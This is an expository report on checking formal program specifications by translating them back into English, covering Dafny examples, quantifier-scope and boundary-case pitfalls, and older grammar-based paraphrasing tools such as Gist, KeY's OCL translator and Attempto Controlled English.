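# Checking formal specifications by translating them back into natural language

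## Why a proved program can still be the wrong program

Formal verification can prove that a program meets its specification, but it cannot show that the specification was the right one. A specification states what a program must guarantee, or what a theorem claims, in a formal language that a machine can check. A person or a language model writes it from a requirement, which is a natural-language description of what somebody wants, such as a comment above a function, a competition problem, or a statute. Back-translation checks whether the specification means what its author intended by translating it into ordinary prose, which a reader or a program then compares with the requirement. Programs built on hand-written grammars did this translation in the 1980s, and language models do it today.

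### What a verifier proves

Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, introduce the vocabulary with a method that returns the largest element of an array. Here is a version of it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```
method Largest(numbers: array<int>) returns (top: int)
  requires numbers.Length > 0
  ensures exists j :: 0 <= j < numbers.Length && numbers[j] == top
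  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < numbers.Length ==> numbers[j] <= top
{
  top := numbers[0];
  var n := 1;
  while n < numbers.Length
    invariant 1 <= n <= numbers.Length
    invariant exists j :: 0 <= j < n && numbers[j] == top
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < n ==> numbers[j] <= top
  {
    if numbers[n] > top { top := numbers[n]; }
    n := n + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which must hold before the method runs. Here the array must have at least one element. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which the method guarantees afterwards. Here `top` must be an element of the array and at least as large as every element (the arrow `==>` means "implies"). These three lines are the specification. The method's code is between the outer braces, along with `invariant` lines, which record facts that stay true on every pass through the loop.

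A verifier turns all this into logical formulas called verification conditions, which, if true, guarantee that the code meets its specification. For `Largest`, the proof is by induction. The invariants hold when the loop starts, with `n` at 1 and `top` at `numbers[0]`, which the precondition guarantees exists. Each pass through the loop preserves them. When the loop stops, `n` equals the length of the array, which turns the invariants into the postconditions. Dafny passes the formulas to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true together. To prove a condition, the solver searches for values that would make it false. If there are none, the condition holds for every array of every length, which testing could not establish.

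Koenig and Leino's *Getting Started with Dafny* lists two main causes of a failed proof: the code conflicts with the specification, or a proof exists but Dafny cannot find it.

### What the proof leaves open

According to the same guide, verification proves that the code matches its annotations, "assuming they are correct, of course!" Its example is a method for computing absolute values whose only postcondition is that the result is at least zero. A body that ignores its input and returns 0 passes verification. So would any body that returns a fixed positive number, because the postcondition allows every program whose result is never negative, not just absolute value.

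Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give a case that is easier to fall for. The requirement is to sort a list. The specification demands that the output be in increasing order, which for an output list r comes to:

∀ i, j: 0 ≤ i < j < |r| ⟹ r[i] ≤ r[j]

A program that discards its input and returns an empty list can be proved to meet this specification. The length |r| is zero, so no pair i, j satisfies the left-hand side of the formula, which makes the formula vacuously true. The specification lacks a clause requiring r to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. The verifier cannot detect this omission because it is given only the program and the specification, not the instruction "sort the list".

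Experts overlook such gaps too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two arrays. It requires every element of the result to appear in both arrays and the result to have no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. Changing one symbol, from a one-way to a two-way implication, fixes this by also requiring every common element to appear in the result. Automated testing of the specifications in the same evaluation found three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications that the human labellers had missed.

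Specifications that allow wrong programs are common outside toy examples like the empty-list program. Amster and colleagues report that the team behind the vericoding benchmark, a collection of verified-programming tasks, read its specifications by hand and found about a tenth of them too weak and a further sixth poorly translated from the task. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of Python contracts that GPT-5 wrote for HumanEval, a set of small programming problems. Of the contracts that raised no false alarm on the correct program, only 39.5% rejected every deliberately broken version of it.

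Barry Boehm distinguished verification from validation in *IEEE Software* in 1984. UC Irvine's *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), a set of course slides, gives his definitions. Verification determines whether the products of one phase of development fulfil the requirements from the previous phase, and validation checks whether the finished software complies with its requirements. The slides summarise these as "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" In a University of Sussex text, verification checks the software against the specification, and validation checks whether the specification captures the customer's needs. Back-translation is a form of validation, but it can check a specification against those needs only as the written requirement states them, and people do not always write down what they mean.

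### Why no algorithm settles the question

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, puts the obstacle plainly: there is "no algorithmic way" to ensure that a specification matches the user's intent, because the intent comes in informal language and the specification is a formal object. Dai and colleagues make this exact. For a program specification ψ, let ⟦ψ⟧ be the set of input–output pairs that ψ admits. Two specifications are equivalent when their sets are equal, and a solver can test that by searching for a pair that one admits and the other rejects. For a requirement η, let ⟦η⟧ be the set of pairs that the user intends. A correct specification is one for which

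⟦ψ⟧ = ⟦η⟧

The definition is clear, but no machine can apply it because only the user knows ⟦η⟧. In the sorting example, the pair ([3, 1, 2], [ ]) is in ⟦ψ⟧ but not in ⟦η⟧. A person can see this immediately, but a solver can't because it has no formula for η.

A specification can miss in either direction. It is too weak if it admits behaviour that the user does not want, and too strong if it rejects behaviour that the user does want. (The literature's own words are treacherous here. Lahiri calls a specification "complete" when it rejects wrong outputs; Dai and colleagues call that property "soundness" and use "complete" for the opposite one.)

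The text of a requirement can often be read in more than one way. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reader expects [1, 2, 3, 4], while another expects [1, 3, 4], with every copy of the repeated number removed. It therefore helps to distinguish the requirement, which is the text, from the intent, which is what its author meant. A specification is faithful if its meaning matches the requirement, but if the requirement is badly worded, a faithful specification can still fail to capture the intent.

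If a trusted specification of the same task already exists, the difficulty mostly disappears, because the new specification can be checked for equivalence with the trusted one. Several benchmarks work this way. But as Amster and colleagues observe, the method applies only "once someone has written the answer down", and a programmer who had the right specification would not need to generate another. Tests are an easier substitute. Lahiri describes a procedure that takes known input–output pairs, checks that the specification accepts them, then corrupts the outputs and counts how many corruptions the specification rejects. The common-elements specification failed this check. The procedure needs somebody to supply right answers, and it covers only the inputs and corruptions in the test set.

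The specification can still be checked against the requirement itself. One way is to show both to a language model and ask whether they agree, which this report calls a direct judge. Amster and colleagues object that a model that has just read "sort a list" is biased towards interpreting the specification as one about sorting. The alternative is the round trip, which translates the specification back into natural language and compares the result with the requirement.

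### The forms of the round trip

A round trip is a translation followed by its reverse, so that the start and the end are in the same language and somebody can compare them. Machine translation from natural language into a formal language goes by the name of autoformalization; many papers call the reverse step informalization. The simplest loop starts from prose:

requirement → specification → new prose; *compare the requirement with the new prose*

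This form of checking compares the requirement with a description of the specification, both in English. In claimcheck, for instance, one model describes the specification without access to the requirement, and another compares the two texts. The main advantage is that the comparison includes the user's own words. The weakness is that English has no equivalence test. Two sentences can share almost every word and differ in meaning, or share no words and mean the same thing, so the verdict depends on how a person or a model reads them.

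The other basic loop starts from a formula:

specification → prose → new specification; *compare the two specifications*

A solver can now compare the two formulas, and if it proves them equivalent, that proof is exact. But the comparison no longer includes the requirement. Accurate translators will turn the order-only sorting formula into the sentence "the result is in increasing order" and then back into the same formula. The loop measures how well the translators preserve a formula, whether or not that formula captures the requirement.

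A longer loop tries to have both the requirement and the solver:

requirement → specification → new prose → second specification; *compare the two specifications*

Amster and colleagues describe a system by Amrollahi and colleagues that formalizes a statute, translates the result back into natural language, and then formalizes that translation. An SMT solver decides whether the two formalizations agree, but this comparison does not include the original statute.

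Clover, by Sun and colleagues, also includes the program in the comparison. It takes a docstring (the comment that describes a function), a specification and code, and checks every pair in both directions. The Dafny verifier checks the code against the specification. For the other five directions, a language model regenerates one item from another, and a test compares the new version with the original. Clover accepts the set only if all six checks pass.

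### What a pass or a failure can mean

A failed check is evidence of a difference, but it doesn't show where the difference arose. The specification may be unfaithful, which is what the check is meant to find. The back-translation may have dropped a condition from a sound specification, or, in loops that formalize the back-translation again, that last step may have introduced an error. The comparison can also be at fault, since Dafny may fail to prove that two equivalent sets of annotations are equivalent, as Sun and colleagues note. Finally, the requirement may support two readings, as with the duplicates, and every translation may be acceptable. The failure is still useful in that case, but the English is what needs to be fixed.

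A passed check is harder to interpret than a failed one. The specification may be faithful, or there may be a shared error, a mistake that both translations make or preserve, so the comparison finds no difference.

Which mistakes stay hidden depends on the loop. Suppose a model has turned "sort the list" into the order-only formula. An accurate back-translator writes that the result is in increasing order. A careful judge who compares that sentence with the requirement can notice that it does not mention keeping the items. The longer loop misses the mistake, because an accurate formalization of the sentence reproduces the defective formula. Now suppose the back-translator is careless, recognises the formula as a sorting specification and writes "sorts the list". The English texts now match, so comparing them does not reveal the mistake. The longer loop might reveal it, because a fresh formalization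 of "sorts the list" may include the missing clause, and the solver will then report a difference. But the model left the clause out when it worked from nearly the same words, and it may well do so again.

Dai and colleagues found that the formula-to-formula check often passes wrong specifications. They ran it on specifications that language models had written for LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The check accepted at least one specification for 52.00% of the tasks. By their tests, only 12.97% of the tasks had any correct specification in the initial pool of candidates. So for at least three quarters of the tasks on which the check passed something, everything it passed was wrong. They attribute much of the trouble in such oracle-free checks to correlated errors, meaning that models tend to repeat the same mistakes across samples and even across models.

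The worth of a pass can be put in a formula. Let f be the share of specifications that are faithful, a the share of faithful ones that pass, and b the share of unfaithful ones that pass. Then the share of passes that are deserved is

fa / (fa + (1 − f)b)

If a hypothetical check passes 90% of faithful specifications and 30% of unfaithful ones, and half of all specifications are faithful, then three in four of those that pass are faithful. If only a tenth of all specifications are faithful, the share falls to one in four. If the check passes faithful and unfaithful specifications at the same rate, a pass carries no information about whether a specification is faithful. A high pass rate on faithful specifications is therefore little evidence that a check works until somebody has also measured its pass rate on specifications with the kinds of mistakes translators really make.

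Even when a specification rightly passes the check, the result shows only that it matches the requirement as written. If the author wrote "remove duplicates" and meant the less usual reading, the specification and its back-translation can agree with the text and with each other while the program does the wrong thing. The author might notice the error if the back-translation spells out what happens to a repeated number, but an automatic comparison with the original words would miss it. An evaluation of any particular design therefore needs to establish which departures from the requirement make the back-translation differ from the original text, and which go undetected because both translations preserve them.

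## What English loses: quantifier scope, boundary cases and unchanged state

A specification with one wrong symbol can have the same natural English translation as the correct one. The English may be ambiguous and fit both formulas, or it may omit the detail in which they differ. A reader may also assume the usual meaning regardless of what the formula contains. That reader may be a person comparing two texts or the language model writing the back-translation, which has to read the formula first.

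### One server or several

Take the requirement "every request is handled by a server", in a system with two requests, r₁ and r₂, and two servers, A and B. Two formulas fit the sentence:

∀r ∃s Handles(s, r)

∃s ∀r Handles(s, r)

Under the first formula, each request has a server, possibly a different one each time. Under the second, a single server handles every request. If server A handles only r₁ and server B handles only r₂, the first formula is true and the second is false. The second implies the first but not the reverse, so writing the first when the second is intended makes the specification too weak, and the opposite mistake makes it too strong.

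Suppose the author wants one server to handle every request because that server numbers them in order of arrival. If a model writes the first formula, the specification still allows the split between A and B. The formula's natural back-translation is "every request is handled by a server", which matches the requirement word for word, so the check passes.

The main problem here is ambiguity, because a competent speaker could use the sentence to mean either the same server or possibly different ones. The back-translator also left out "but not necessarily the same one", which it could have added. An engineer used to load balancers will picture several servers without noticing the other reading. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, discuss the same ambiguity in "Every student read a book", and cite an audit of autoformalization datasets in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate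 reading.

Once two inequivalent formulas have the same translation, no later step can recover the difference. Anyone who compares the shared sentence with the requirement must pass both formulas or fail both. Formalizing the sentence again doesn't help, because the second translator returns one formula, which can be equivalent to at most one of the original two. A solver will therefore flag at least one of them, but which one depends on how the second translator formalizes the sentence. If it produces the for-all-exists reading, the loop passes the several-servers formula and flags the one-server formula, whichever the author wanted.

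FOL-Proof avoids the false alarms. It uses a hand-built grammar of English to derive the readings that a sentence allows, turns them into logic by fixed rules, and asks a solver whether the candidate formula φ is equivalent to any of them. If M(N) is the set of admissible readings of a sentence N, the condition is

∃ I ∈ M(N): φ ≡ I

By this standard both server formulas are faithful. That is correct as a judgement about the sentence, but it doesn't tell the author which formula the specification contains.

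### How language models choose a reading

The evidence suggests that translators have fairly fixed preferences among readings, so repeating a translation is less likely to expose an ambiguity than if they chose at random. *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (2023) found that the models of the time tended to produce one reading of an ambiguous sentence and almost never the other. For scope ambiguities, the models' overall preference matched people's, but people's choices also varied with the vocabulary, and the models' choices generally did not. A person will probably assume many badges in "every visitor wore a badge" and one book in "every visitor signed a guest book". A translator that ignores such differences will consistently misread one of the two sentences.

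*Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (Fang, Li and Cong, 2025) tested seven models for these preferences. It paired sentences such as "Every child climbed a tree" and "A child climbed every tree" with short stories that suited one reading or the other, and measured the probability each model assigned to the sentence after each story. For the English "every … a" sentences, six of the seven models significantly favoured the story in which each child climbed a different tree, as people do. For "a … every", people prefer the reading in which one child climbed all the trees, but four models significantly favoured the story with different children and none significantly favoured the story with one child.

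In both word orders, the models leaned towards for-all-exists, so rewording the one-server formula's back-translation as "a server handles every request" would not have helped with these models. The evidence is limited because the models were small (at most 7 billion parameters) and are now old, and because the experiment measured the probability of sentences rather than the formulas a model would write. The stories also don't fully separate the two readings, since "every child climbed a tree" is true on both if all the children climbed the same tree.

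More recent models do better but still miss readings, even when told to look for them. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) had models translate English into a logic that describes what groups of agents can bring about no matter what the other agents do. Their prompt told the models to list every admissible reading of a sentence with ambiguous scope. Accuracy was 0.85 to 0.88 on the 187 test sentences with one reading. On the 31 with two, where an answer had to contain both, GPT-5.4 scored 0.68 with worked examples in its prompt, and the best fine-tuned open model scored 0.63. Two other fine-tuned models scored 0.33 and 0.27. Models usually failed by returning only one reading or merging the two. With so few sentences, each score is uncertain by about 0.17 either way, so the ranking is unreliable, but every system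 scored much lower on these sentences than on those with one reading. Another language model graded the answers that didn't match the reference exactly, and it agreed with human experts on 81.8% of an audited sample.

Even listing a sentence's possible readings can be hard. The dataset stores two formulas for "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area", one in which each rover acts alone and one in which the rovers act as a coalition. In the paper's appendix, the readings differ instead in whether the rovers avoid the same area or different ones. These two distinctions are independent, so the sentence has at least four readings. A safety engineer would probably mean something else, that no rover ever enters any hazardous area.

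### The largest element, except the first

The specification of `Largest`, the method that returns the largest element of an array, has a second kind of weak point. Suppose its last clause starts the index range at 1 instead of 0:

```
ensures exists j :: 0 <= j < numbers.Length && numbers[j] == top
ensures forall j :: 1 <= j < numbers.Length ==> numbers[j] <= top
```

Dafny numbers array positions from 0, so on [9, 3, 5] the second clause compares `top` with 3 and 5 but never with 9. The specification now admits 5 as well as 9. The slip is an easy one to make, because the loop in the program rightly starts at 1, having dealt with the first element already. The correct program still verifies, so the proof gives no hint that anything is wrong. (If both clauses started at 1, the specification would reject 9, the correct program would fail to verify, and somebody would have to look.)

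A literal back-translation would be "`top` is an element of the array and is at least as large as every element from position 1 on". Even this is ambiguous, because many readers take position 1 to be the first position. A looser version, "at least as large as the other elements", omits the range. The most likely version, "returns the largest element", is unambiguous and complete but false of the formula. A model will write this if it recognises the pattern and fills in the rest.

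As with the careless translation of the sorting formula, the back-translator has corrected the specification in the English but not in the formula. This is more likely when a wrong specification closely resembles a familiar one, so the check is weakest on small errors. Names also make it more likely. Sun and colleagues rename the method `foo` when they have GPT-4 rebuild code from a specification, which at least removes that cue.

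English can also hide the difference between < and ≤. Suppose a method must list user IDs in increasing order, each ID once. The clause r[i] ≤ r[j] for i < j allows [4, 4, 7], while r[i] < r[j] does not. "In increasing order" can describe either clause, because only some people take "increasing" to rule out equal neighbours. "Sorted by ID" leaves open whether IDs can repeat. A reader who knows that IDs are unique probably won't think about repeats.

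Special return values are another boundary case where readers fill gaps. One HumanEval task asks for the largest index whose element is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such index. Dai and colleagues sampled 30 specifications for this task from one model. Only five were correct, and the most common wrong version, which appeared eight times, allowed −1 for every input. For [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], the right answer is 1 because 0 is smaller than 6, but this version also accepts −1. A fair English summary of it would be "returns the largest such index, or −1", and almost every reader would mentally add "if there is none".

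English descriptions tend to leave out empty inputs. In Clover's example of a maximum method, the specification requires the array to have at least one element. The docstring that GPT-4 generated says that the method returns the maximum value and that this value is an element of the array, but it doesn't mention the precondition. GPT-4 still accepted it as equivalent to the original docstring, which didn't mention the precondition either. The omission was harmless there because the specification included the precondition. But the same docstring would also fit a specification without it, which no program could meet because an empty array has no element to return.

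### A swap that can change everything else

In the next example an accurate translation is not enough. This method should swap the first two elements of an array:

```
method SwapFirstTwo(a: array<int>)
  requires a.Length >= 2
  modifies a
  ensures a[0] == old(a[1]) && a[1] == old(a[0])
```

The `modifies` line permits the method to change the array, and `old` refers to a value before the call. Given [1, 2, 3], the method should produce [2, 1, 3]. The specification also admits [2, 1, 7], because it puts no constraint on the third element. It needs a frame condition, a clause about what stays the same:

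```
  ensures forall k :: 2 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] == old(a[k])
```

Artificial intelligence researchers encountered this difficulty, which they called the frame problem, when they tried to describe actions in logic. A description of what an action changes doesn't imply that everything else stays the same, and listing everything that stays the same is tedious. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995) examined the problem for software in *On the frame problem in procedure specifications*. One shorter approach is to state, for each variable, the conditions under which it may change. Dafny partly solves the problem by preventing changes to existing objects that the `modifies` line doesn't list. But that line lists the whole array, so every element may change unless a postcondition restricts it.

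The back-translation "swaps the first two elements" can hide a missing clause in the formula. The postcondition states only that the first element ends up with the second's old value, and the second with the first's. The English has no troublesome ambiguity and omits nothing from the postcondition, but readers will assume that the other elements don't change, because in ordinary English things that nobody mentions stay as they were. Someone who asks a friend to swap two books on a shelf does not add that the other books should stay in place.

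To expose the defect, the translator would have to write something like "the other elements may take any values", which corresponds to no clause of the formula. A formula leaves endless things unconstrained, but the `modifies` line limits how many the translator has to cover. For everything the method may change, the translator can state what the specification guarantees, even if it guarantees nothing.

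As in the sorting example, a second model that formalizes "swaps the first two elements" from scratch may add the missing clause. If it does, a solver will find that the two specifications differ on [2, 1, 7].

### Preconditions that no input satisfies

A back-translation can be exact, complete and easy to read, and its reader can still miss that the specification promises nothing. This method is meant to give a free seat to the next person in a queue:

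```
method SeatNext(waiting: int, free: int) returns (seat: int)
  requires waiting > 0
  requires free > 0
  requires waiting > 0 ==> free == 0
  ensures 1 <= seat <= free
```

In English, the conditions are that somebody must be waiting, a seat must be free, and people wait only when no seat is free. They contradict each other, even though each sounds like a sensible rule, because the first and third force `free` to be 0 while the second requires it to be positive.

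A verifier proves that every run starting in a state that satisfies the precondition ends in a state that satisfies the postcondition. No state satisfies this precondition, so the claim is true of every program and every postcondition, even `false`. The English is complete and unambiguous, but readers assume that somebody who lists conditions has in mind a case that meets them.

A solver can check this without any translation by looking for values that satisfy all the preconditions at once, and the check is worth running before anyone reads the prose. It catches only contradictions, so a precondition that excludes most of the intended inputs will still pass. Dai and colleagues guard against both problems in their tests. They give a specification no credit for rejecting a wrong output if its precondition had already excluded the input, and they count excluding a valid input as an error.

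### The price of exact prose

The obvious remedy is to make the back-translation state every detail. For two quantifiers this costs little: "one server handles all the requests" is short, and few people will misread it. For the maximum, the exact version is already clumsy:

> At every position from 0 up to but not including the array's length, the element is at most the result, and at some position in the same range the element equals the result.

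That is 38 words in place of "the largest element". The mistaken range would be visible, but only as a 1 that should be a 0, which is about as easy to overlook in the sentence as in the formula. With more quantifiers, the prose needs variables to track which server goes with which request, and it becomes a word-for-word reading of the formula. Someone who can reliably check such a sentence could probably learn to check the formula.

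Ranta (2026), in *Symbolic Informalization*, works on this problem for mathematics, producing the prose with fixed rules rather than a language model. He says the output of earlier rule-based systems tends to become hard to read as statements grow more complex. His own system, Informath, turns a formal statement about two odd integers a and c into three short sentences, ending with "Then ab + bc is even for all integers b." The result is exact and pleasant to read, but the statement is short and mathematicians have long-established ways of writing such things. Ranta calls fluency "a genuine research problem". Grammar-based translators, which are older than language models, face the same choice between exact and readable text.

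The conflict is hard to avoid because fluent prose stays short partly by leaving out what readers already know. Readers of "the largest element" fill in the range themselves, so the same phrase can make a faulty formula look correct.

A concrete case can take less effort to check than exact prose. Dai and colleagues found an example in a HumanEval task that asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word. The task doesn't say what to do if the word to be found is empty. Of 22 valid specifications that a model wrote directly, 13 were in a group that required "true" for an empty word in "abc", and two were in a group that required "false". When the model wrote in two specially built formal languages instead, eight of ten specifications in one language were in the "false" group, and all ten in the other were in the "true" group. The user can choose between the two by answering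 one question about the empty word, without reading either formula or its exact translation. But the question arose only because the model had produced both versions.

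## Paraphrasing specifications by grammar, before language models

A language model that recognises a familiar pattern may describe the usual specification for that pattern instead of the one it was given. The back-translators of the 1980s and 2000s could not make this mistake, because they applied hand-written rules that gave the English for each construct of the formal language. The rules contained nothing about sorting, for example, so the program could not turn a faulty sorting specification into a correct English one, although readers could still misread the result.

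### A port with one pier

In the early 1980s, researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute were developing Gist, a language for specifying what a system should do. One of them, Robert Balzer, hoped to generate programs from specifications automatically. In *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming*, Balzer (1985) points out that this requires both a compiler and a way to determine that the specification is the intended one.

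Swartout (1982), in *GIST English Generator*, gives six reasons why Gist specifications were hard to read: strange syntax, removal of redundancy, lack of thematic structure, hidden interactions between distant parts, no record of why the specification is as it is, and reliance on text alone. His generator dealt with the first two and part of the third.

*Tools for Specification Validation and Understanding* (Balzer, Cohen and Swartout, 1983), the project's final report, lists three uses for the English paraphrases. Customers could read the specification that served as their contract with the programmer, specifiers could look for their own errors, and newcomers could learn Gist. The group had built the tool mainly for people who didn't know Gist. In *The GIST Behavior Explainer*, Swartout (1983) reports that they were surprised when experienced users found it helpful for locating errors.

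The report's main example is a specification for a harbour manager. It includes this line:

```
type port(Pier | pier ::unique);
```

The line declares a relation between ports and piers. The `::unique` part means that each pier belongs to one port. The line doesn't specify how many piers a port has, so Gist applies its default, which is also "unique". The generator therefore wrote "Each port has one pier", and it gave each pier one slip for the same reason. According to Balzer and colleagues, the specification's author saw the mistake immediately, since ports should have several piers and piers several slips.

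The error showed up in the English because the generator's rule had to put something before "pier", so it printed a default that the formal text left blank. This works for omissions that the formal language fills with a default. It would not help with the missing frame condition in `SwapFirstTwo`, which has no default to print.

A stranger consequence of the same English, which the report doesn't discuss, is that moving a ship to a pier never changes anything. A manager may move a ship to a pier only if that pier is the one at the manager's port and the ship is already in its slip. The move then assigns the ship to that pier's slip. With one pier and one slip, the ship is already there. Each sentence is clear, but a reader has to combine three of them to notice the problem.

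The group built a second tool for interactions of this kind. A symbolic evaluator works out what a sequence of actions allows without needing particular inputs, and another program describes the results in English. Swartout demonstrates it on the specification of a package-sorting machine. One step calls for moving "a box", and two boxes seem eligible. But moving the second would put it in a switch that the next step has to set, and a separate rule forbids setting an occupied switch. The program reports that the first box must move and explains why.

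The evaluator produces far too many facts to print, so the program selects those its developers expected a user to find surprising. The summary therefore loses the main advantage of the direct translation, which covers every part of the specification. If the summary doesn't mention a consequence, a reader can't tell whether it was absent from the evaluator's results or left out as uninteresting.

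Even the direct translation needed some human input. For an action that moves a ship s to a pier p, the specifier had to label s as the thing moved and p as the destination. Swapping the labels would make a correct specification read as "move the pier p to the ship s". Balzer and colleagues kept such annotations to a minimum, partly because they thought a translation with fewer of them was more likely to be accurate.

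The evidence that the paraphrases helped is anecdotal. The report describes the harbour case and mentions that the tool made several errors more apparent, but does not count the errors readers found or missed.

### One tree, two renderings

Twenty years later, a group at Chalmers University of Technology built a tool that generated the formal text and the English from a common source. The formal text was in the Object Constraint Language (OCL), which adds precise conditions to diagrams in UML, a standard notation for software design. The tool became part of KeY, a project to bring formal specification and verification into industrial software development. *An Authoring Tool for Informal and Formal Requirements Specifications* (Hähnle, Johannisson and Ranta, 2002) describes the tool's design.

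The tool uses Grammatical Framework, a system Ranta helped create for writing grammars. It stores a specification as an abstract syntax tree, which records how the parts fit together but not how to write them down. One set of rules turns the tree into OCL and another into English.

Their example is a queue of integers with an operation `getFirst`, which returns the first element without removing it. In simplified notation, the tree for its postcondition is:

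equal(result, first(asSequence(self)))

Here `self` is the queue, and `asSequence` converts it to OCL's built-in sequence type, which has an operation for taking the first element. These are the rules the tree needs:

| Part of the tree | OCL | English |
|---|---|---|
| self | `self` | the queue |
| asSequence(x) | `x.asSequence()` | x |
| first(x) | `x->first` | the first element of x |
| result | `result` | the result |
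| equal(x, y) | `x = y` | x is equal to y |

The program works from the inside out. For English, `self` becomes "the queue", and the conversion adds no words. The next rule produces "the first element of the queue", and the last one produces "the result is equal to the first element of the queue". The OCL rules build `result = self.asSequence()->first` from the same tree in the same order.

In the tool's editor, a user fills in the tree by choosing from menus, and the English and OCL versions both update with each choice. Someone who reads only English can therefore write OCL.

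Rules like these always give the same text for the same tree, so if the English changes between two versions of a specification, the specification or the grammar has changed. A language model may word the same formula differently each time. A bad rule also produces the same fault wherever it applies, so fixing the rule corrects the fault everywhere.

Because each rule builds its phrase from the phrases for the parts, a clause can disappear only if somebody wrote a rule that discards it. The rule for `asSequence` discards the conversion, which Hähnle and colleagues leave out because it is necessary in OCL but of little interest in English. This is harmless for `getFirst`, but it loses a distinction when an operation compares the queue with another queue called `other`. The formula `self = other` requires them to be the same object, while `self.asSequence() = other.asSequence()` requires only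 that they hold the same numbers in the same order. Under the rules in the table, both become "the queue is equal to other".

### The same words before and after

The paper's specification for `dequeue`, which removes the first element and returns it, has a gap that the translation preserves. The precondition is that the queue is not empty. One part of the postcondition requires the result to be the old first element. The other part concerns what remains:

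```
self.size() > 0 implies
  self.asSequence() = self.asSequence@pre()->subSequence(2, self.size() + 1)
```

In an OCL postcondition, `@pre` marks a value from before the call, and everything else refers to the state afterwards. So if n elements remain and n is above zero, they must be the old elements from position 2 to position n + 1. (OCL numbers positions from 1.)

If the queue is [4, 7, 9], a correct `dequeue` returns 4 and leaves [7, 9], which meets the condition with n = 2. Leaving only [7] also meets it, with n = 1, because the formula doesn't require n to be one less than the original size. Leaving an empty queue meets it too, because the condition applies only when something remains. So the specification allows a program that returns the first element and deletes all the others. Hähnle and colleagues explain that they included the size condition because `subSequence` can't return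 an empty sequence, but they don't mention this effect. Adding a clause that the size falls by one would rule out such programs.

The generated English is accurate, but it makes the gap harder to see. It renders `@pre` as "at the start of the operation" and adds no phrase to mark values after the call. The precondition therefore becomes "the size of the queue is greater than zero", and the postcondition begins "if the size of the queue is greater than zero". The precondition describes the queue before the call, but the "if" clause describes it after. A reader who takes both to mean "before" will think the "if" clause is always true, so the rest of the postcondition always applies.

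The grammar could avoid this by printing "at the end of the operation" for the unmarked values in a postcondition. This would be more explicit, but it would repeat the phrase in almost every line.

### From class names to English words

In *Translating OCL to Natural Language* (2005), Burke and Johannisson tried the system on existing specifications for Java Card, a version of Java for smart cards. The contract for one operation, which checks a PIN, lists six conditions for success and three results. The basic grammar put all of them into one sentence, joined mostly by "and". A separate program rearranged the tree before translation so that the conditions and results came out as bulleted lists, which make it much easier to see where the conditions end.

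Even with the lists, the English can make two values hard to tell apart. One condition compares the PIN stored on the card with the PIN that the user entered. These are `self.pin` and `pin` in the OCL, but "the pin" and "*pin*" in the English, so a reader can distinguish them only by the article and the italics.

Somebody also had to add vocabulary for every new class and operation to the grammar by hand, which Hähnle and colleagues list as a limitation. Burke and Johannisson generated most of the entries from the names in the class diagrams. The class `OwnerPIN` became "owner PIN", and the operation `isValidated` became "is validated". Some entries needed editing, such as `maxTries`, which first came out as "max tries" and which a person changed to "maximum number of tries". The translation depends on these names being accurate. If a programmer used `maxTries` for the number of tries remaining,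 the English would still read "maximum number of tries".

Burke and Johannisson consider the output acceptable to a human reader, but that is their own judgement, not the result of a reader study. The "Evaluation" section of the 2002 paper discusses advantages and limitations but reports no test with users.

Heldal and Johannisson later used the tool in *Customer Validation of Formal Contracts* to let customers check specifications. The English keeps the formula's vocabulary, so they wrote the formulas in terms a customer would know, such as "card", "account" and "balance". Their cash machine example shows how a readable contract can still be wrong.

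The operation that checks the PIN returns one of three results. The paper explains that `Correct` means the machine accepts the PIN, `Wrong` means the user gets another chance, and `Abort` means the user has entered the wrong PIN too many times. The contract adds one to the number of tries and then applies these rules:

- If the PIN is right and the number of tries is at most 3, the result is `Correct`.
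- Otherwise, if the number of tries is at most 3, the result is `Wrong`.
- Otherwise, the result is `Abort`.

After a third wrong PIN, the count is 3, so the result is `Wrong` and the user should have another chance. But the next attempt raises the count to 4, and the result is `Abort` even if the PIN is right. The contract therefore conflicts with the paper's description of the results. A customer who worked through four attempts using the generated English would probably find the conflict, but each rule seems reasonable when read alone. Heldal and Johannisson do not describe any trial in which customers looked for errors.

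### Where better English becomes risky

In *Translating between Language and Logic* (2011), Ranta argues that simple, useful translators of this kind are easy to build with existing tools, and that they can produce reasonably varied English. Fully general translation between logic and natural language is much harder, and some of its problems have no solution.

Much of the difficulty comes from trying to make the text less mechanical. Hähnle and colleagues mention a way to shorten "x is even or x is odd" to "x is even or odd". This is safe when x is a single number, but it would also turn "every number is even or every number is odd", which is false of the whole numbers, into "every number is even or odd", which is true. A program must therefore apply each such rule only where it preserves the meaning, and every new rule is another possible source of error.

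### Attempto: the author as the judge

The systems described so far start from an existing formula. With Attempto Controlled English, which Norbert Fuchs and colleagues at the University of Zurich began developing in the 1990s, the author instead writes in a restricted form of English. A parser translates the text into logic and then paraphrases the logic in the same restricted English. This completes a full round trip, and the author compares the paraphrase with the original text to check the parser's interpretation.

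The parser uses fixed rules to give each accepted sentence one reading. Quantifiers take effect in the order they appear. "Every request is handled by a server" therefore allows a different server for each request, and an author who wants a single server must write "There is a server that handles every request." In "A clerk opens a drawer with a key", the phrase "with a key" modifies "opens", not "a drawer". To say that the key is inside the drawer, an author must write "a drawer that contains a key".

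The paraphrase of the first sentence would be roughly "If there is a request X1 then a server handles the request X1." An author who wanted one server to handle every request may notice the problem, which an automatic comparison with the original sentence would miss. But the paraphrase doesn't state that the servers may differ, so the author has to look for that possibility.

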